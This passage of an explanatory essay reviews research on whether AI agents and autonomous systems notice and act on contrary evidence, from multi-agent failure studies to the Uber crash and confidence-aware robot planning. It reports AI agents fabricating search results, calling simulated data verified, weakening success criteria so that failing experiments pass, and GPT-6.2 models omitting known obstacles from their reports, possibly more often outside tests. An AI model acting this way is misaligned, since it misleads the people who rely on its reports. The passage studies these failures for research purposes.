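Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 29 came from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. The other seven came from a mixture of systems. All the runs came from two public collections released in 2025, so the systems are older than current ones.

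A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, read each run from beginning to end and looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. It recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it before the failure became visible, and how the agents responded. Each recorded step points to a place in the log so that other people can check it, but the researchers have not yet measured how well Claude's annotations agree with a person's.

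People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, which allows a partial check of Claude's labels. Claude placed the start of the error at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The earlier placements are not necessarily disagreements, since the human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the mistaken belief behind that step may have formed earlier. The errors typically began about 18% of the way through a run. The most common kind was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as asserting the result of a search that the agent never performed.

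In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the mistaken belief or action appeared before the failure became visible. An agent acted on the evidence in only 7 of these runs. In another 41, agents received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19 runs, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The one remaining run may fall under the annotation scheme's category for evidence that no agent saw.

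The agents noticed the evidence in the 19 runs where they wrote about it. In the 41 runs where they did not mention it, they may have overlooked it, or they may have lowered their confidence slightly and continued, as models did in the laboratory when they read conflicting documents.

In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the error began, so the agent should never have formed the belief. In the other 36, the evidence came later and should have made the agent less certain, just as a contrary laboratory result should make a doctor less certain of a reasonable diagnosis.

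The two main systems also failed differently.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 59 |
| Contrary evidence appeared | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from error to visible failure | 18 | 5 |
| Final answer that no agent wrote | 55% | 0% |

The last row comes from a technical fault. A content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding program then printed its own final answer. Some of these agents might have used the evidence if their runs had continued.

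### New plans that keep the old belief

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. In another 14, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. The agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Wang and colleagues report that four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form.

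For example, an agent might be 90% sure that a web page lists a museum's opening hours. If the hours are there, each search finds them 80% of the time. After one failed search, the probability that the page lists them should fall to 64%. If the searches fail independently, it should fall to 26% after two failures and 7% after three. An agent that keeps changing its search terms treats each failure as evidence only about the terms, so it stays 90% sure that the page lists the hours.

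The finding that no response removed the error is weak evidence that agents can't correct their errors, because it follows almost entirely from the method. The annotator recorded errors whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any error that the agents had fully corrected. The agents did correct some errors. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the start later than the human label, the labeled step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure. The study therefore describes unsuccessful recoveries but doesn't measure how often recovery succeeds.

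The description can still help developers choose safeguards. A common one saves an agent's state at intervals so that it can go back after an error. According to Claude's annotations, returning to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, according to the annotations. The researchers didn't rerun any of the tasks with such a judge, and a judge may overlook evidence or raise false alarms.

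### Solutions that agents found and left alone

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by planting the evidence themselves and counting every run. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, did this with complete solutions to the agents' tasks. In two sets of tasks, they put the solution in the agent's working directory as a file named "solution.sh". In the third, AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts per task. They counted an agent as using the solution if any of its commands referred to it.

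| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, notes, calendars) | over 90% | at most 6% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the command in 97.5% of runs but called it in only 0.5%. The command could have helped, since the model solved only 40.5% of these tasks without a planted solution and 43.1% with one. Engländer and colleagues write that even well-configured agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs. On Terminal-Bench, however, a version of Command A trained on similar tasks found the solution in 79.7% of runs and used it in 50.3%, or about 63% of the runs in which it found one.

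More reasoning helped on two of the three sets of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found with reasoning set to low and 46% with it set to high. In AppWorld it used almost none at any setting. Agents given a special tool for editing files solved more of the software tasks but used fewer of the solutions they found. The researchers suspect that these agents start editing before they have looked around.

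Training also affected how often the agent used a planted solution. When solutions were planted, a version of Command A trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of those tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on a broader set. But the AppWorld version used the planted solution less often, 3.7% against 6.3%, and solved slightly fewer tasks when it had ten attempts.

This experiment tests attention to surprising information, which is different from doubt. The solution file doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, so the agent doesn't need to become less certain. An agent that ignores the file may already have a good plan. Like the dart on the board, the file is improbable in advance, but it gives the agent no reason to distrust its model of the situation.

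An agent might also leave the file alone because using it would be cheating, and counting commands can't distinguish this from inattention. Inattention is probably at least part of the explanation, because telling agents to investigate every file they found led them to use the most solutions on Terminal-Bench and also gave the best results on the original tasks, where there was nothing to cheat with.

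To test whether an agent becomes less certain, researchers could plant evidence against something it is relying on. For instance, they could add a note to the project's files that the finished program will run on a different software version from the one the agent has assumed. They could then measure whether the agent checks the version or continues without checking. An agent that overlooks such notes can't become less certain because of them, so the low rates in the table suggest that agents might do poorly on this test, though they don't prove it.

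### Anomaly blindness in automated research

Part of a researcher's job is to notice results that shouldn't have occurred. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that propose ideas, run experiments and draft papers, while other agents criticize each output. The system completed thousands of rounds of work in more than ten fields over three months, and its builders catalogued the failures that remained.

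Sun and colleagues call one of these failures anomaly blindness. A program trained to control a robot never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as completing normally, and the system did not notice the problem. In other robotics experiments, videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, and an agent treated them as normal evidence. Sun and colleagues explain that noticing an anomaly means comparing data with an expectation, and that the system has no internal model of what to expect. The surprise measures described earlier also need an expectation. But the examples fit equally well with the possibility that the agents could have predicted a normal result if asked, but never compared the data with that prediction.

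In another failure, which the builders call plausible false attribution, a bug in a search program reversed its scores, so the program explored the worst option at every step. When asked to explain the poor performance, the AI system gave a coherent explanation based on how the search formula explores, but did not inspect the scores. Sun and colleagues classify this as a failure of perception, in which an agent can't realize that something is wrong. They reserve "reasoning" for cases in which the agent sees the relevant information but draws the wrong conclusion. The example seems to fall between the two, because the AI system knew that performance was poor but did not doubt its own code.

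A ready explanation can keep evidence from changing an agent's belief. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its code is correct, and that poor performance occurs 10% of the time with correct code and 80% of the time with a bug. Poor performance should then lower the agent's confidence in the code to about 70%. If the agent invents a reason to expect poor performance 80% of the time even from correct code, its confidence stays at 95%.

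The system sometimes changed the standard instead. When a method kept failing, it accepted a tracking error of five meters, and in another case it raised the success rate from zero to 100% by weakening the definition of success. The same system could also give in too easily to criticism. One of its agents, which refined research ideas, accepted every criticism from a reviewing agent, including a claim that an earlier paper conflicted with the idea. The reviewer had read only the paper's abstract, and the conflict didn't exist.

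The builders give examples of these failures but do not report how often they occur. They say that no agent in the system can detect anomaly blindness. However, the examples do not show how many anomalies the agents caught, and people are more likely to remember the ones the agents missed.

### Explaining a power-grid controller with false readings

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini would notice that another system's evidence was false. A program tracked German electricity demand hour by hour, updated a probability distribution for it, and adjusted generation. After each step, a language model received the program's previous estimate, the new reading, the new estimate, the forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence explaining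 the action to an operator.

The researchers added 600 megawatts to the true demand reading for ten steps. The program's estimate drifted by as much as 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, called the readings suspicious or recommended checking them. At the last step, GPT-4o wrote that demand was "edging above" the forecast and described the increase in generation as routine, treating the gap as a real rise in demand.

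Raval and colleagues do not conclude that the models generally miss false readings, because they did not run a simple statistical detector on the same data as a baseline. If such a detector had also missed the change, we could infer little from the models' failure to mention it. The program's forecasts were off by 403 megawatts on average even with true readings. If those errors follow a normal distribution, about 23% of them are larger than 600 megawatts, so a single error of that size is weak evidence of a false reading. Ten in a row would be stronger evidence, but each explanation covered a single step, and the model did not see the earlier steps. The researchers also tested only one size of error.

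The prompt also discouraged doubt. In it, the researchers told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math", and asked why the program had chosen its action, not whether the readings made sense. They left out the program's own measure of uncertainty. In a second test, the researchers selected, for each model, 20 steps at which the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, and added misleading context implying that the action was right. The models justified the action in 80% to 95% of cases. A model asked to justify an action may do so even if it would have judged the action unlikely to be right, so these explanations are weak evidence of what the models would have concluded if asked directly whether the action was right.

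### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

An agent that has noticed a problem can still leave it out of its report. For example, an agent adding up a company's sales from 12 monthly files might find one file missing and estimate that month's sales. If it doesn't mention the estimate, the reader will take the total as exact, however uncertain the agent was.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On most alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

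The card's summary, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through point by point, describes the omitted obstacles as "known". If that is accurate, the models noticed the obstacles but didn't report them. OpenAI also says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This fits the same reading, because an instruction to report obstacles can't help a model that never noticed any. Neither fact shows whether the obstacles made the models less certain of their results. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If models report more carefully when they recognize a test, omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in tests.

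## A fatal crash and a robot built to doubt its predictions

A self-driving car also has to judge how far to trust its predictions, and it may have only seconds to do so. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and obtained the car's internal data, which show how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go.

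### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was driving the car in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour at night, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

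| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
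| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The car began to slow before an alert sounded at 0.2 seconds, but only because it was going to turn right at the next intersection. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

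### How the software discarded its evidence

The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted movement. It combined a typical goal for the object's class with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. But whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. If the new class was "other", the software assigned no goal either. It then assumed the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

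This explains the pattern in the table. At 4.2 seconds the software relabeled Herzberg as a vehicle, had no history for this "new" vehicle, and predicted that it would stand still. By 3.9 seconds the software had kept the label long enough to build up some history, and it predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. When the software next changed the label, it discarded that history too.

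Herzberg's movement was much steadier than the software's labels for her. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's final report, she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. She got about five feet closer to the car's lane each second, whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. A straight line through her earlier positions would have led into the car's path.

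The label changes were also evidence that the software couldn't identify the object. Suppose that the software can't identify 1% of the objects it tracks, and that a label change is ten times as likely for these objects as for others. If the changes are otherwise independent, three of them raise the probability that the software can't identify the object from 1% to 91%. But software that treats a relabeled object as new can't use this evidence, because it doesn't connect the new label to the earlier ones.

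The label "other" was the software's closest equivalent to doubt, and it made the car less cautious. Someone who doesn't know what an object is should allow for more ways it might move. The software instead assumed the object wouldn't move, which gave the car no reason to brake while Herzberg was still outside its lane. The published record contains labels and paths but no probabilities, so we can't tell how much confidence the software assigned to each label. Better calibration might not have helped, since the fault lay in how the software used the labels.

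Labeling Herzberg a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem either, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept labeling her a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

### A second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than the software's normal limits allowed. Uber had designed the software not to brake for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, as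 it did in Tempe.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard on an empty road can cause a crash. But the software double-checked only its conclusion that there was a danger, after acting at once on each earlier conclusion that there was none.

### The operator and the company

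The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she wasn't watching because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

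The Board also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had done little to counter this. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. It had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

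Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

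The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Even with the same software, an attentive operator or an active Volvo braking system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### Software changes after the crash

Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with a version from September 2018, the software recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show what keeping the earlier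 positions would have achieved on its own, because the new software also labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, which the old software never did.

The second-by-second record of the crash shows unusually clearly how the design failed, but a single crash can't show how often that failure occurs. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Nobody has reported how many times the software lost track of such a person without harm.

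More recently, in April and May 2026, several of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into freeway construction zones, and on a single day seven of them passed between the cones that closed off a lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The filing leaves the cause field blank and doesn't include the software's confidence, so we can't tell whether the software detected signs of a closure and overrode them. The updated software slows down when it detects that the car *may* be in a construction zone, so an uncertain detection is now enough to trigger caution. Slowing down is not always enough, though. Another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that "may slow but not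 stop" on detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The construction-zone update did not end the problem either. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three within days of a further update. Waymo says that these caused no collisions or injuries, and it was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

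### A robot that checks its model of a person

Uber's software had no way to become more cautious when a person behaved unexpectedly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot designed to do so. The robot, a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors), flies across a room where a person is walking. It predicts the person's path with a simple model in which people walk straight to a known destination. The model is sometimes wrong, for instance when the person steps around spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about. The robot keeps estimating how well the model fits the person's movements and makes its predictions less certain when the fit is poor.

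The model gives each possible action u a value Q(x, u), where x is the person's position. The value is higher the shorter the total route to the destination would be after that action. The probability of an action is then

P(u | x, β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ_v exp(β Q(x, v))

where the sum runs over all the actions v that the person could take. If β is large, the person almost certainly takes the best action. If β is zero, every action is equally likely.

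Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, so a low value means that the model doesn't explain what this person is doing now. Other researchers who use this formula usually call β the rationality coefficient and read a low value as a sign that the person is acting irrationally, but it is rational to walk around a puddle of coffee.

The robot does not know β, so it spreads its belief b over about ten possible values and applies Bayes' rule each time it sees the person take an action:

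new b(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ_γ P(u | x, γ) b(γ)

where the sum runs over all the possible values γ of the parameter.

Suppose a person can take a direct step, with a value of 0, or a sidestep to the left or right, each with a value of −1. The robot considers only two values of β, 5 and 0, and starts out 90% sure that β is 5. If β is 5, the person takes a direct step 98.7% of the time and each sidestep 0.7% of the time. If β is 0, each of the three steps has a probability of one-third. A sidestep is therefore about 50 times as probable if β is 0 as if it is 5, and after seeing one, the robot is about 85% sure that β is 0.

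| | At the start | After one sidestep | After two sidesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that β is 5 | 90% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Predicted chance of a direct step | 92% | 43% | 34% |
| Predicted chance of each sidestep | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.48 bits | 1.55 bits | 1.58 bits |

One surprising step more than triples the entropy, and a second brings it almost to the maximum for three options. The robot has learned that its model predicts the person's movements poorly, but not where the person is going. The hypothesis that β is 0 works like the "something else" that Savage wanted to add to every list of hypotheses. It also answers Barnard's objection, because it assigns a definite probability to every action.

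To plan a flight, the drone applies the formula repeatedly to calculate the probability that the person will be in each place at each future moment. It adds a margin for its own flight errors and rejects any point on a planned route where the chance of a collision is above 1%. As the predictions spread out, more of the room exceeds that limit, so the drone keeps a greater distance from the person.

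### Why older observations count for less

A person who has walked predictably for a minute may still swerve. If the robot treated β as fixed, a long record of direct steps would make it very slow to react. In the example, after 20 direct steps, the robot would need to observe seven sidesteps before β = 0 became the more likely value.

Fisac and colleagues avoid this by treating β as something that can change over time. Between observations, the robot moves the probabilities of the different values of β slightly closer to equal, so older observations gradually lose influence. Suppose it replaces each probability b in the example with 0.9b + 0.05. During a long direct walk, its belief that β is 5 settles at about 97% after each step, and a single sidestep then lowers it to 20%.

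Discounting prevents the robot from ever becoming fully confident, even in someone who fits the model perfectly. With this amount of discounting, it never gives a direct step more than about a 94% chance, although the correct figure for such a person is 98.7%. Chance sidesteps also cause false alarms. A person with β = 5 takes a sidestep about once in 75 steps, and without discounting, it takes four direct steps to return the robot's confidence to its earlier level.

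### Results and the cost of caution

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the robot that updates its confidence with two whose confidence stayed fixed, one at a low level (β = 0.05) and the other at a high level (β = 10).

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
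|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known destination | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Person steps around a spill unknown to the robot | Greatest when confidence updates | Shortest when confidence updates |
| Person visits two known destinations, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when confidence updates |

The robot with constant high confidence did not change course for a person avoiding the spill and came dangerously close, while the robot with constant low confidence made large detours. More generally, caution can leave a robot with no route that it accepts as safe if its predictions allow for a person being almost anywhere.

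More surprisingly, the low-confidence robot also came closer than the updating one to people who avoided the spill. One possible reason is that the 1% limit can fail when a prediction is very vague. The room was 3.66 meters square, and a collision meant the drone was inside a 0.3-meter square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of a collision at any one point would be only 0.7%, before adding the margin for flight errors. A robot with no information about the person's position could therefore judge most routes safe, so greater uncertainty makes a robot more cautious only if its decision rule is designed that way.

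The 1% limit is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the riskiest moment of a flight and not to the whole flight. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be almost 10%. The risks are not independent, because a person who is far away now will still be fairly far away a moment later, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic. They rely on the robot to keep replanning as its predictions change.

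The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, which shows that a robot can estimate its confidence quickly enough to use it in flight. The demonstration also shows that updating this confidence can improve both safety and speed compared with fixing it at either of two extremes, 0.05 and 10. A fixed value between them might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one. The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and they all walked in the same few patterns.

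The method would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. An infrared motion-capture system measured each walker's position about 235 times a second, and the robot never had to identify the walkers as people, which is where Uber's software failed. A car using the method would also have to keep its confidence estimate when an object's label changed. If it reset the estimate to the prior each time, it would lose the record of surprising behavior, just as Uber's software lost the record of positions.

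### Later systems

Other researchers have since applied the idea to traffic. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) adds a similar parameter to predictions of how nearby vehicles will accelerate, but a high value means low confidence. The system updates its belief often, because a prediction model may suddenly become less accurate when another driver starts to change lanes.

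Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, predict where pedestrians will go with an ensemble of neural networks and use the ensemble's uncertainty to constrain the robot's route. They tested the planner offline on out-of-distribution walks in a narrow corridor. This method needs no hand-written model of how people choose their steps, but the robot's caution depends on how well the ensemble's uncertainty reflects its errors. The experiments on image classifiers showed that this varies with the training.

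In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) present a faster version of the original approach, which was limited by its speed. They note that robots in earlier real-world demonstrations had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people. Their version follows thousands of simulated walks in parallel on a graphics processor instead of calculating a probability for every possible position. It produces predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They used it to steer a robot among several people.

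Lu and colleagues also have the robot estimate a person's destination and its own confidence together, an option that Fisac and colleagues had described. This lets the robot distinguish two explanations of a surprising step. If a shopper in a grocery store turns away from the milk and heads straight for the bread, the robot can revise its estimate of the destination and soon be confident again. If the shopper's path doesn't lead to any destination on the robot's list, the robot shifts its belief to low values of β for all of them, and its prediction spreads out.
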